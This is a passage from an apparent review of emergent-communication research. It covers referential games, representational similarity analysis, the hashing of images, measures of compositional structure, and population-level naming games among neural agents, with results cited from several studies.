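Take three pictures, two of dogs and one of a car, with these invented similarities:

| Pair | Input features | Speaker | Listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 and dog 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Dog 1 and car | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Dog 2 and car | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

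The speaker and listener rank the pairs by similarity in the same order, so their score with each other is 1. Each scores −0.5 against the input, where the two dogs are the most similar pair. The agents therefore represent the images similarly to each other, but not as a person would see them.

The real agents showed a milder version of this pattern. In the game with identical pictures, 96 of the 100 runs succeeded, and in those the speaker and listener scored 0.98 against each other but only 0.33 against the input features. In the four failed runs, the agents matched each other much less (0.39) and stayed closer to the input (0.58 for the speaker and 0.42 for the listener). Showing the agents different pictures helped only a little. In that game, 19 of 100 runs succeeded, with scores of 0.90 between the agents and about 0.4 against the input.

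Moving away from the input is not necessarily a bad sign. As Cangelosi's networks learned categories, their representations of members of the same category became more alike. Bouchacourt and Baroni checked for the same effect, since their agents never had to tell one dog from another, but found the reverse. On a scale where the average pair of pictures scores 0, the similarity of two pictures of the same concept fell from 1.94 in the input to 0.57 in the speaker. For example, two avocados went from 0.82 to −0.27, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. Cangelosi's networks had to give all circles the same name, whereas nothing in the photograph game rewarded the speaker for treating two avocados alike.

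Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise, without any further training.

| Training game | Test: same pictures | Test: different pictures | Test: noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

A listener guessing at random would win 50% of the time. The agents trained on different pictures did slightly better on noise than on the game they had trained for, so that game did not require them to rely on what the pictures showed.

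When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which of the two noise patterns was the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed for over 99% of pairs. They took this as a sign that the speaker compares the two inputs instead of describing one. With 100 symbols, this test alone can't show that, because a speaker that gave every pattern its own fixed name would also usually change its symbol. But they saw the same patterns of results with vocabularies of as few as two symbols, where a speaker that used two fixed names equally often would change its symbol for only about half the pairs.

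The agents' code depended on what they perceived, and their representations of the pictures matched almost perfectly, but the code did not express human concepts. Their success on noise shows that they could win without recognising any object, so we can learn little from their success about what a symbol means. The symbols may still have been related to objects, since the purity scores were above chance and a symbol can respond to both an object and some low-level feature.

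### Making low-level tricks fail

In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) found a way to stop agents from communicating about noise. Their speaker saw only the target and sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the listener had to find the target among 128 photographs. The agents learned to see from scratch on 1.3 million pictures from 1,000 categories. In some runs, the speaker and listener trained on differently cropped, recoloured and blurred versions of each picture.

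Dessì and colleagues compared the symbols with the human category labels using normalised mutual information. This measure is 0 if the symbol gives no information about the label and 1 if each fully determines the other.

| Training views and vision networks | Success on photographs | Success on noise | Match with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same view, one shared network | 92.8% | 84.7% | not above chance |
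| Same view, separate networks | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Different views, one shared network | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |
| Different views, separate networks | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |

Agents trained on different views could not communicate about noise at all: they did no better than guessing, which gives 0.8%. Their accuracy on photographs fell by about ten percentage points, presumably because they could no longer use details that only an identical copy would share.

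The symbols of the agents in the last row often had a theme that a person could recognise. One appeared with images of birds on branches, another with dogs indoors and a third with things that glow in the dark. English has no single word for any of these themes, but a short phrase can describe each one, so they are much easier to put in a dictionary than "more of some quality". Dessì and colleagues did not test whether people could use the symbols and left open whether the code was readable enough for people to work with.

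As with the wine agents, communication may not be the main reason these symbols are readable. Dessì and colleagues also took a vision network that had learned to match different views of the same picture without sending any symbols, and used a standard algorithm to sort its output into 2,048 groups. These groups matched the human labels about as well as the agents' symbols did (0.59).

Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, describe the unwanted solution as hashing. A hash identifies one particular picture without conveying what it shows. They measured hashing through the listener's errors. The listener ranked 128 small pictures by how well they fitted a short message, and about 14 of the pictures belonged to the same class as the target. If the message conveys the class, the other pictures in that class should also rank near the top. Their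 average rank would be about 7 if the message fully captured the class and about 60 if it were a pure hash.

| How the vision network learned | Success | Average rank of the target's class |
|---|---|---|
| From human labels, then fixed | 90% | 46 |
| Only by playing the game | 94% | 57 |
| By playing with different views | 72% | 42 |
| By playing and judging how a picture was rotated | 72% | 43 |
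| By playing with different views and judging rotation | 53% | 37 |
| From different views without labels, then by playing and judging rotation | 84% | 40 |

When a network learned only from the game, its symbols were close to pure fingerprints of the images. This suggests that the pretrained features in the earlier work had supplied much of whatever human meaning the symbols had. The rotation task helped because it is hard to tell which way up a car is without recognising something about cars. Rotating the speaker's pictures and adding noise, without requiring it to judge the rotation, had left the average rank at 56.

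In most of these runs, messages that conveyed more about the class also made it harder to pick out the exact picture. Learning from different views before the game reduced this trade-off, with 84% success and an average rank of 40. Even at the best rank, 37, the messages were closer to a fingerprint of a single picture than to a description of its class. Mihai and Hare could not determine what else the messages contained. It might have been something a person would mention, such as colour, or only a more robust fingerprint.

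### Perception and language shape each other

Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, could measure what messages contained because they used artificial scenes. Their 64 objects combined four colours, four sizes and four shapes. Before the game, they trained each agent's vision network to recognise the objects, and they biased some agents' networks. For example, they made an agent sensitive to colour by giving it partial credit for mistaking a small red cylinder for any other red object.

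They scored how much the messages M revealed about an attribute, such as the object's colour O, with

E = 1 − H(O | M) / H(O)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the colour before reading the message and H(O | M) is what remains afterwards. If the message always gives away the colour, E is 1. If it reveals nothing about it, E is 0.

When both agents had the same bias, the average score was 0.87 for the attributes they were biased towards and 0.47 for the others. The speaker's bias influenced the code more than the listener's did. This supports the prediction that an agent's categories depend on its senses, and extends it to agents that receive the same pixels but have learned to see them differently. Even without a deliberate bias, the vision networks represented colour much better than size or shape, and the agents talked mostly about colour.

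In further runs, Ohmer and colleagues let the vision networks change during the game. They used representational similarity analysis to compare an ordinary agent's representations with a template based on all three attributes. The similarity score rose from 0.44 before the game to more than 0.5 on average, whether the agent learned an existing code or helped to create a new one. Communication therefore brought the agent's representations closer to the attributes a person would name, whereas the representations of Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents had drifted away from their input.

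The design of the game probably explains much of the difference. Ohmer and colleagues' agents saw different images of the target, in which the background and viewing angle could vary but colour, size and shape could not. They also had to keep recognising the objects while they learned to communicate. The attributes that helped them win were exactly the ones people had used to define the objects, which may not be true with photographs of the real world.

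### Modern image encoders

Better image encoders have not removed the problem by themselves. Current encoders capture the content of pictures much better than VGG, which dates from 2014. In 2024, *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* repeated the similarity analysis with agents that used DINOv2, a modern encoder trained without labels. It found the same drift, and the agents could still communicate about noise. The drift also occurred with two other encoders and was greatest with CLIP, which had learned from pictures paired with text.

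The same study then tried to prevent the drift directly, by adding a penalty to the training objective:

L = (1 − r_SL) + (1 − r_SI) + (1 − r_LI)

Each r is a similarity score, between speaker and listener (SL), speaker and input (SI), or listener and input (LI). The penalty kept the agents' representations close to the input without making the agents less successful. The agents still did better than chance on noise, and they were no better at telling apart pictures such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. Evidently, an agent can represent a picture faithfully and still send a message about something else.

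Vision networks with different designs and training histories can learn a common code. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, trained seven such networks to communicate with one another. Averaged over all pairings, they picked the right picture out of 64 about 97% to 98% of the time. There was some evidence that the messages reflected high-level concepts as well as low-level features. However, each message was a list of 16 or 64 continuous numbers, with nothing like separate words for a person to read.

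Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, returned to discrete symbols and dropped the shared reward. Two agents look at differently cropped views of a photograph and take turns proposing a caption of five invented tokens. The listener compares the proposal c* with its own caption c and accepts it with probability

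min(1, p(v | c*) / p(v | c))

where p(v | c) measures how well caption c fits what the listener itself sees. If the proposal fits half as well as the listener's own caption, for example, the listener accepts it half the time. It then learns from whichever caption it has kept.

The agents came to use the same captions for pictures with recognisable common themes. The variety of captions depended on the listener's judgement. Agents that accepted every proposal ended up with only about four captions, compared with about 91 under the normal rule.

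| Pair of encoders | Similarity of what the agents see | Agreement between the agents' captions | Agreement between captions and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical DINOv2 encoders | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Large and small DINOv2 encoders | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| DINOv2 and MAE, another type of encoder | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

All these figures come from representational similarity analysis. Agents with less similar encoders shared fewer captions, and in the last pair each shared caption also covered a wider mixture of pictures. A person's vision differs from both agents', so we might expect people to share only the coarser categories with them. Ochiai and colleagues did not test this.

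The figures in the last column measure whether similar pictures get similar captions. An arbitrary code can be informative without this property. The English word "cat", for example, looks more like "car" than like "lion". The low figures therefore don't mean that the captions carry almost no information about the pictures.

In *EmCom-Diffusion*, Omoto and Taniguchi (2026) avoid this difficulty by trying to recover the picture from the message. They trained a speaker with a DINOv2 encoder to send eight tokens that let a listener find the target among 128 photographs. They then trained an image generator to draw each photograph from its message alone and measured how closely the drawings resembled the originals. The similarity score was 0.64 for the agents' messages, 0.49 for random tokens and 0.73 for human captions. The human captions had an advantage because the generator had already been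 trained on English.

The messages clearly contain a good deal of information about what the photographs show, and an outsider with enough examples can extract it. The richer messages may be due to the harder game, since picking one photograph out of 128 requires seven yes-or-no distinctions and picking one out of two requires only one. Omoto and Taniguchi can't yet tell whether the tokens preserve the identity of objects, their layout or their texture, and they point out that a token may stand for something English has no word for. The messages seem to convey the general look of a picture better than the details that distinguish it from similar ones. Omoto and Taniguchi's listener found the target 99% of the time among 32 randomly chosen photographs, but only 71% of the time when the other 31 were the closest look-alikes.

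## How neural agents combine symbols

Omoto and Taniguchi's agents sent eight tokens for each photograph, but nobody knows what any one token contributes, or whether it contributes the same thing in every message. To study how agents combine symbols, researchers usually replace photographs with objects whose attributes they already know.

Suppose a world has 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles (such as dotted or filled). Agents could use 64 unrelated names, one for each object, or they could combine just 12 words, one for each colour, shape and style. A language built from reusable words like these is compositional.

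It is also much easier to decode. A person who knows that the language has a fixed place for each attribute can look at the message for one object, then change one attribute at a time and see which word changes. The starting object and three changes to each of the three attributes make ten examples, which are enough to read all 64 messages. If the objects had unrelated names, each example would give the person the meaning of only one message.

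Here are two codes for a smaller world of four objects.

| Object | Regular code | Irregular code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | KA | KA |
| Red square | KO | KO |
| Blue circle | TA | TU |
| Blue square | TO | KI |

In the regular code, K means red, T means blue, A means circle and O means square, so someone who knows the first three messages can work out the fourth. In the irregular code, the fourth message is KI, which can't be worked out from the first three. Agents using either code would win every game about these four objects. The difference matters when agents train on three of the objects and then meet the fourth.

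### A score for structure

The usual measure of this kind of structure is topographic similarity, which tests whether similar objects have similar messages. For every pair of objects, the researcher counts the attributes on which they differ. The researcher also finds the edit distance between their messages, which is the smallest number of symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of numbers. The method is much like representational similarity analysis.

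| Pair | Attributes that differ | Edit distance, regular code | Edit distance, irregular code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The regular code scores 1, because its distances match the differences between objects exactly. The irregular code scores 0, because its messages are 1.5 letters apart on average whether the objects differ in one attribute or both. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) still uses topographic similarity as its main indicator of compositional structure, now for agents built on large language models.

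The score can be too low for a language that people would consider compositional. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026), a review of about ten years of research, gives the example of "My dog is large" and "He is big, my hound". The two sentences mean nearly the same thing, but their edit distance is large because they use synonyms and a different word order.

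Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, added a stricter measure called positional disentanglement. It tests whether each position in a message is reserved for one attribute:

posdis = (1/L) Σ_j [I(s_j; a) − I(s_j; b)] / H(s_j)

Here L is the number of positions and s_j is the symbol in position j. Attribute a is the one that s_j gives the most information about, b is the one it gives the second most about, and I(s_j; a) is the amount of information it gives about a. H(s_j) measures how much the symbol varies. The regular code again scores 1, because its first letter depends only on colour and its second only on shape. The irregular code scores 0, because each letter gives as much information about colour as about shape.

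### Fewer symbols and no memory

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) used a world of 64 objects to find out when neural agents develop a compositional code. One agent, A-bot, sees an object, such as a green dotted square. The other, Q-bot, doesn't see it but has to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and style. Q-bot sends one symbol and A-bot replies with one. After a second exchange, Q-bot guesses. Each agent gets a reward of 1 if both attributes are right and −10 otherwise.

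The agents trained on 80% of the objects and then played with the rest. In all three settings they were right every time about the objects they had trained on.

| Setting | Q-bot's symbols | A-bot's symbols | Both attributes right, new objects | At least one right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vocabulary | 64 | 64 | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| One symbol per attribute and value | 3 | 12 | 38.5% | 88.4% |
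| Small vocabulary, A-bot without memory | 3 | 4 | 74.4% | 94.9% |

If Q-bot guessed the two values at random, it would get both right about 6% of the time and at least one right 44% of the time.

With 64 symbols and two replies, A-bot can send 4,096 different pairs of symbols. It mostly ignored Q-bot's questions and used the pairs as names for whole objects. Some objects had more than one name. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a filled red triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. The agents did badly on the new objects because they had never agreed on names for them.

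In the second setting, the agents had exactly enough symbols to give each attribute and each value its own, as a person designing the code probably would, but they didn't. Q-bot used its first symbol to ask for both attributes at once (X for style and shape, in either order), which made its second symbol redundant. A-bot then had to identify one of 16 combinations of values and could choose from 144 pairs of replies. The meaning of its second reply depended on its first, so a dictionary of single symbols would have been useless.

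In the third setting, Kottur and colleagues cut A-bot's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory after each round, so its reply could depend only on the object and the latest question. Q-bot now used Y to ask for the shape, X for the colour and Z for the style. A-bot's replies were also consistent. After Y, 1 meant triangle and 2 meant square, while after X, 1 meant blue and 4 meant red. Anyone with the full list of meanings could follow the conversation, even about an object the agents had never seen.

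Kottur and colleagues conclude that agents won't develop such a code unless limits on how they can communicate push them towards it. Their results support this but don't show which limit matters, because the vocabulary and the memory changed together. The world was also tiny, leaving only about 13 objects for testing.

### Agents that move around

Kottur and colleagues were responding to a series of reports that agents had developed languages people could interpret. One was *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2018), in which agents move around a simulated two-dimensional world with coloured landmarks. Each agent has a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to a landmark or look at it. At each moment, it can send one symbol from a vocabulary of 20, and all agents share the reward. They can't refer to a landmark as "the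 top one", because each agent sees the world rotated by a different random angle.

The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmark colours and individual agents. Mordatch and Abbeel labelled the symbols with English words such as GOTO and GREEN after seeing how the agents used them. With two agents, a typical message was GOTO followed by GREEN. The action came first because the listener could then start moving towards the middle of the landmarks before it knew which one to go to. When there was only one landmark or one action, the agents developed no symbol for it.

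Mordatch and Abbeel also rewarded agents for keeping their active vocabulary small. Each use of a symbol c added log p(c) to the reward, with

p(c) = n_c / (α + n − 1)

where n_c is how often agents have used that symbol so far, n is the total number of symbols used, and α is a constant. If α is small, a symbol that accounts for half of all earlier use costs about 0.7 points each time, and one that accounts for 1% costs about 4.6. Popular symbols therefore become more popular, and synonyms tend to disappear.

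It is hard to say whether the physical world or this pressure produced the compositional code. Mordatch and Abbeel partly credit the pressure and partly credit training on many different tasks, but they report no run without the pressure. They also gave agents an extra reward for predicting each other's goals, which encouraged clear messages. Kottur and colleagues' agents had no world to move in and still developed consistent words when their vocabulary was small and A-bot had no memory, so a physical world isn't necessary. In Mordatch and Abbeel's experiment, the physical world seems to have mainly affected the order of the symbols and which ones the agents left out.

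Vocabulary pressure doesn't always help either. Bailey and colleagues contrast this experiment with one by Luna and colleagues, in which a penalty on both message length and variety of symbols made agents worse at describing new combinations. They suggest that the pressure for short messages caused this, and say that Mordatch and Abbeel applied none. But Mordatch and Abbeel penalized their agents for every symbol they sent, so pressure for short messages can't fully explain the difference.

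The physical world mattered more when Mordatch and Abbeel removed the symbols. Agents that could see where others were looking pointed at a landmark by gazing at it. When they could see only each other's positions, the agent with the goal went to the landmark to guide the other one there. When the other agent could see neither gaze nor position, the first agent pushed it to the landmark. A person watching would probably understand these signals without a dictionary because each one, unlike an arbitrary symbol, leads to the place it is about.

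### New combinations without a compositional code

Kottur and colleagues' results suggest that agents need a compositional code to describe new combinations. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. Their speaker received an object with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and the listener had to name the object's value for each attribute. The researchers left one combination in ten out of training.

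The number of possible combinations strongly affected whether agents could describe new ones. With two attributes of ten values each, agents failed on every new combination, but with 100 values each, they described new combinations almost perfectly. The larger number of training examples was only part of the reason. When Chaabouni and colleagues kept the number of sampled combinations at 10,000 but drew them from 200 values per attribute instead of 100, accuracy on new combinations fell from 92.7% to 22.8%. Each value appeared with a smaller share of the other attribute's values, so agents had less evidence that the attributes were separate. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions about neural networks from very small worlds, and cite Kottur and colleagues' study as an example.

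Agents that described new combinations well did not generally have more compositional codes. Chaabouni and colleagues tested for a link between the two in 141 settings, using three measures of compositionality, and found a significant one in only four. Chance could produce nearly that many. Among codes in one setting that worked for more than 98% of new combinations, topographic similarity, one of the three measures, ranged from 0.11 to 0.64.

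Two of these codes show how the difference affects a reader. Both used three symbols to describe two attributes, and both worked for over 99% of new combinations. In the first code, the third symbol mostly gave one attribute, the second mostly gave the other, and the first cleared up any remaining ambiguity. When Chaabouni and colleagues replaced the first symbol with one from another message, the listener still got both attributes right 61% of the time, so a dictionary for the other two positions would be imperfect but useful. When they replaced any one symbol in the second code, the listener got both attributes right only 3% to 8% of the time. A person therefore can't read a new message in this code by looking up each symbol, even though a listener network can understand it.

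This doesn't prove that the second code has no system. Bailey and colleagues note that such codes may be compositional in ways the usual measures miss. Chaabouni and colleagues did find that agents whose code scored above 0.5 on positional disentanglement were very likely to succeed with new combinations. So a compositional code can help agents handle new combinations, but they can also succeed without one.

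### Codes that are easier to learn

Structure matters more to agents that have to learn an existing code. Chaabouni and colleagues paired each trained speaker, left unchanged, with an untrained listener. In their main test, the correlation between topographic similarity and the listener's learning speed was 0.87 when the listener had the same design as the original one, and 0.35 when it was a simpler type of network. The two figures were closer together with most other message lengths and vocabularies.

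People also benefit from compositional structure. *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2024) compared how people and neural networks learned the same ten artificial languages. Groups of people had invented these languages in an earlier experiment to describe four unfamiliar shapes moving in different directions. According to a preprint of the study, *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2023), each language had 23 labelled scenes, and the languages' topographic similarity ranged from 0.09 to 0.85. Ten people learned each language, as did 100 small networks trained from scratch. The large language model GPT-3.5 received the labelled scenes as text. All the learners then made up labels for new scenes.

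| Structure of the language | New scene | Person | Small network | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Shape 2 moving at 360° | kokoke | seefe | tik-tik |
| Middle | Shape 3 moving at 60° | powi | powu-u-u | powee |
| Fairly high | Shape 1 moving at 225° | fas-huif | fas-huif | fas-huif |
| High | Shape 2 moving at 360° | nif-k | nif-kks | nif-k |

The more structured the language, the more the networks' new labels resembled those that people made up. The small networks eventually learned the known labels of every language well, so as training went on, structure helped them less with memorising and more with labelling new scenes.

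This is encouraging for communication between agents and people, since both can extend a regular code in the same way without consulting each other. But people invented these languages, and the small networks received shape and direction as separate numbers. Galke and colleagues expect the task to be harder for networks that have to find these attributes in raw pixels. The study therefore doesn't show that neural agents would invent such a code, or that they would divide what they see into shape and direction.

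### What seems to produce structure

Bailey and colleagues conclude that a compositional code emerges only if agents have fewer symbols than meanings. This is compatible with a further result of Chaabouni and colleagues, whose agents needed many more possible messages than there were objects to describe. Agents can have few symbols but many possible messages, since a vocabulary of 100 symbols gives a million different three-symbol messages. Bailey and colleagues also report good results from periodically replacing listeners with untrained ones, which favours codes that are easy to learn.

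Another approach divides the information among several speakers. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), agents that each saw only some of the frames from a scene described its properties together. A compositional code developed in all 80 runs with four agents and in 54% of runs with two. A single speaker with 625 possible messages developed one in 7 of 20 runs.

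These methods may not work on larger systems. Bailey and colleagues estimate that most speakers in the studies they reviewed had fewer than about six million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. Most of the agents also described simple objects with a known list of attributes.

### Compositional codes that people can't read

People can't understand even a perfectly compositional code on sight, because its words are as arbitrary as those in Lewis's game. In the world of 64 objects, if each attribute has a fixed place in the message, a code that uses English words with their usual meanings has a topographic similarity of 1. So does a code that uses "red" for square and "dotted" for blue, because the score depends only on the distances between messages. Likewise, *nif-k* follows a clear rule, but someone who hasn't learned the language can't tell what it means.

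A person also has to recognise the attributes that the parts stand for. Suppose agents describe rectangles with two symbols, one for area and one for elongation. Their code is completely regular, but a researcher who scores it by width and height will find that each symbol depends on both. People have words for area and elongation, but if the attributes were abstract mixtures like the one behind *bogezi*, each symbol could have a constant meaning that nobody could put into words. Bailey and colleagues cite research showing that neural networks can learn compositional functions that people don't understand.

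This is a practical problem with photographs, which have no agreed list of attributes. Of the 26 studies in the review that used topographic similarity, only three applied it to images without such a list. In two of those, the score poorly predicted whether agents could describe new images.

Conversely, a message can be readable without being compositional. Galke and colleagues mention the German word *Schimmel*, which means "white horse" but contains neither the word for white nor the word for horse. German speakers understand it because they have learned it as a whole.

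## Neural agents trained under language-game conditions

In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues trained neural agents under the conditions of a language game. Every agent in a population both speaks and listens, meets changing partners and learns only from its own games. After a failed game, the listener finds out which object the speaker meant.

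### Speaking, listening and imitating

Each agent has two small networks, one that turns an object into a list of 64 numbers and one that does the same for a symbol. To get the similarity sim(e, w) between object e and symbol w, the agent multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides by 8. The agent uses the same networks for speaking and listening, so what it learns as a listener also affects what it says.

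The speaker gives each of its 100 symbols a discrimination score for the target t:

δ(t, w) = sim(t, w) − log Σ_{j≠t} exp(sim(e_j, w))

The sum runs over the other objects in the scene. Its logarithm is usually close to the similarity of the one that fits the symbol best, so the score is much like the discriminative power the wine agents computed. Here are two symbols in a scene with three faces, with invented similarities.

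| Symbol | Similarity to the target | Similarity to the other two faces | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 and 0 | 0.69 |
| B | 3 | 3 and 0 | −0.05 |

B fits the target better than A does, but it fits another face equally well. The speaker turns the scores into probabilities, and here it would almost always send A. Comparing the target with the other faces matters most in large scenes. When Toquebiau and colleagues had speakers score symbols only by how well they fitted the target, success in scenes with ten faces fell from 97% to 38%.

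After a success, the speaker adjusts its networks to make the symbol it sent more probable in that scene. After a failure it changes nothing, whereas a speaker in the naming game lowers the word's score. The listener adjusts its own networks after every game to reduce

L = −log p(t | w) − 0.2 log π(w | t)

where p(t | w) is the probability that it picks the target on receiving w, and π(w | t) is the probability that it would have sent w itself for the same target in the same scene. Raising p(t | w) makes the agent better at understanding its partner. Raising π(w | t) makes it talk more like its partner, which is the imitation part of the training. Like lateral inhibition, imitating one symbol also makes its rivals less likely.

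### One code or several

Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of ten agents for two million games on each of four kinds of material. They compared the full model with agents that swapped roles but did not imitate, and with populations in which five agents always spoke and five always listened. The table shows conventionality, which here means the probability that two agents choose the same symbol.

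| Material | Objects per scene | Full model | No imitation | Fixed roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorReference: patches of colour | 3 | 93.18% | 76.46% | 5.84% |
| ManyNames: objects in everyday photographs | 2 | 94.11% | 53.81% | 1.55% |
| CelebA: celebrity faces | 10 | 82.74% | 68.42% | 13.83% |
| MSCOCO: everyday scenes | 10 | 81.91% | 66.51% | 10.05% |

Populations with fixed roles still won between 83% and 98% of their games. Each speaker used its own code, and the listeners learned all five. More training did not lead the speakers to a shared code. On CelebA, a population with fixed roles needed about 20 million games to reach 95% success, with a conventionality of 16%. The full model reached the same success rate after about 500,000 games, with a conventionality of 74%.

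Adding imitation to the fixed roles raised conventionality on CelebA only from 13.83% to 18.94%. A small gain is to be expected, since the agents that imitated never spoke. Limiting the number of symbols had a much stronger effect. Speakers with fixed roles reached 80.51% conventionality with 10 symbols but only 6.14% with 500. Ten symbols are too few for this game, however, and even the full model won only 76% of its games with them. With 35 or more symbols, the full model came to use roughly 33 regularly, however many were available.

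Larger populations agreed just as well. On ManyNames, populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents reached a conventionality of 91.23%, 91.62% and 92.01% after about 100,000 games per agent, while success fell from 98.97% to 95.89%. In the largest population, each pair of agents had played only about 100 games together on average. But ManyNames is an easy test of agreement, because its scenes contain only two objects. In the main runs on ManyNames, about four symbols made up 95% of the agents' utterances.

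At the other extreme, some pairs swap roles but keep separate codes. *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Graesser, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes a game in which two agents each saw half of a picture, exchanged messages, and then chose the right caption for the whole picture from ten options. Pairs did well together, but an agent that played with a copy of itself did no better than guessing, so it could not understand its own messages. In populations of three or more, agents did as well with themselves as with others, although nothing in the agents' design tied speaking to listening.

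A common code also helps newcomers learn. Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 100 agents on colours, varying the weight given to imitation, and then added an untrained listener to each population. The listener needed about 10,000 games to reach 95% success when the other agents had not imitated each other, and fewer than 5,000 when imitation had the greatest weight. In the more conventional languages, agents used fewer symbols and used each one more consistently.

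Newcomers can change a language as well as learn it. In *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019) added newcomers to Kottur and colleagues' question-and-answer game. They trained five Q-bots and five A-bots, and periodically reset one Q-bot and one A-bot to random weights, which favours languages that are easy to learn. The agents never trained on objects with certain pairs of attributes, such as anything both green and dotted. Accuracy on these objects was 13% without resets and 46% in the best configuration with them. Having several agents usually helped a little even without resets. The choice of which agents to reset (the oldest, the least successful or random ones) made no consistent difference.

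### What the shared symbols stood for

Agents that agree on their symbols may still use them for something no person would name. Toquebiau and colleagues recorded 100,000 games with new faces to find out what the CelebA agents' symbols meant. People had labelled every photograph for 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing a hat, but the agents never received these labels. For each symbol, Toquebiau and colleagues measured how much more often the target face had each attribute than the other faces in the scene did.

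The symbols stood for bundles of correlated traits rather than single concepts. Symbol 71 went with smiling, being young and having blond hair, among other things. Symbol 93 went with being male, having grey hair and not being young, and symbol 57 went with younger men who had light facial hair. These associations were much more consistent from agent to agent than when roles were fixed.

The game probably favours symbols that bundle several traits. A speaker has only one symbol with which to pick out one face among ten. If half of all faces are smiling, a symbol that meant only "smiling" would single out a smiling target in just one scene in 512, because the other nine faces would all have to be unsmiling. A symbol for several traits fits fewer faces, so it is more likely to single out the target.

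A person could write "older man with grey hair" next to 93 and often choose the right face. But age, sex and hair colour tend to go together in these photographs, so the record does not show which of them the agents respond to. Someone using this entry would not know whether 93 applies to a grey-haired woman or a young man with grey hair. The symbols may also depend on things that nobody labelled, such as the lighting, the background or the angle of the head. Speaker and listener receive identical features for each face, and under that condition Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents could win even when the pictures were random noise. Toquebiau and colleagues did not repeat that test.

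### Accepting a name without a reward

The agents in these experiments learned from success and failure. Children learn most words without anyone telling them whether they understood correctly, but they can attend to the same thing as an adult. *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a game with joint attention and no reward.

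Two agents look at the same object from different viewpoints, and each forms its own internal representation z of what it sees. For every name, an agent has a category that describes which representations it expects to go with that name. The speaker proposes a name at random, with names that suit its own representation more likely to come up. The listener already holds some name w for the object. It replaces w with the proposed name w′ with probability

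r = min(1, p(z_L | w′) / p(z_L | w))

where p(z_L | w) measures how well the listener's own representation fits its category for w. Ochiai and colleagues' captioning agents used a version of the same rule. After the agents have gone through all the objects, the listener adjusts its categories to the names it now holds, and the two swap roles. The speaker never learns whether the listener accepted a name.

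The rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a statistical method that draws samples from a probability distribution by proposing changes and accepting them at a calculated rate. Suppose that someone could look inside both agents. Given both representations, the probability of name w would be proportional to P(w) p(z_S | w) p(z_L | w), where P(w) is how common the name is and z_S is the speaker's representation. The speaker knows only its own part, so it proposes names in proportion to P(w) p(z_S | w). For a move from w to w′, the algorithm multiplies the ratio of the names' target probabilities by the inverse ratio of their proposal probabilities:

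[P(w′) p(z_S | w′) p(z_L | w′) / P(w) p(z_S | w) p(z_L | w)] × [P(w) p(z_S | w) / P(w′) p(z_S | w′)] = p(z_L | w′) / p(z_L | w)

Everything about the speaker cancels out of the rule, so the listener can apply it using only its own perception. Over many games, the names still come to reflect what both agents see. Taniguchi and colleagues proved this for the whole game, including the learning of categories.

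Neural network agents played the game with 10,000 handwritten digits and with photographs of ten kinds of fruit and vegetables. One agent saw each picture upright and the other saw it rotated. The agents had ten names to use and no labels. In the table, 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect score.

| Material | Rule | Match with human categories (each agent) | Agreement on names |
|---|---|---|---|
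| Digits | Metropolis–Hastings | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Digits | Always accept | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Digits | No communication | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Fruit and vegetables | Metropolis–Hastings | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Fruit and vegetables | Always accept | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Fruit and vegetables | No communication | 0.64, 0.65 | −0.08 |

A program with access to both agents' representations scored 0.81 on the digits and 0.74 on the fruit and vegetables, about the same as the agents. Agents that accepted every name also copied each other's mistakes.

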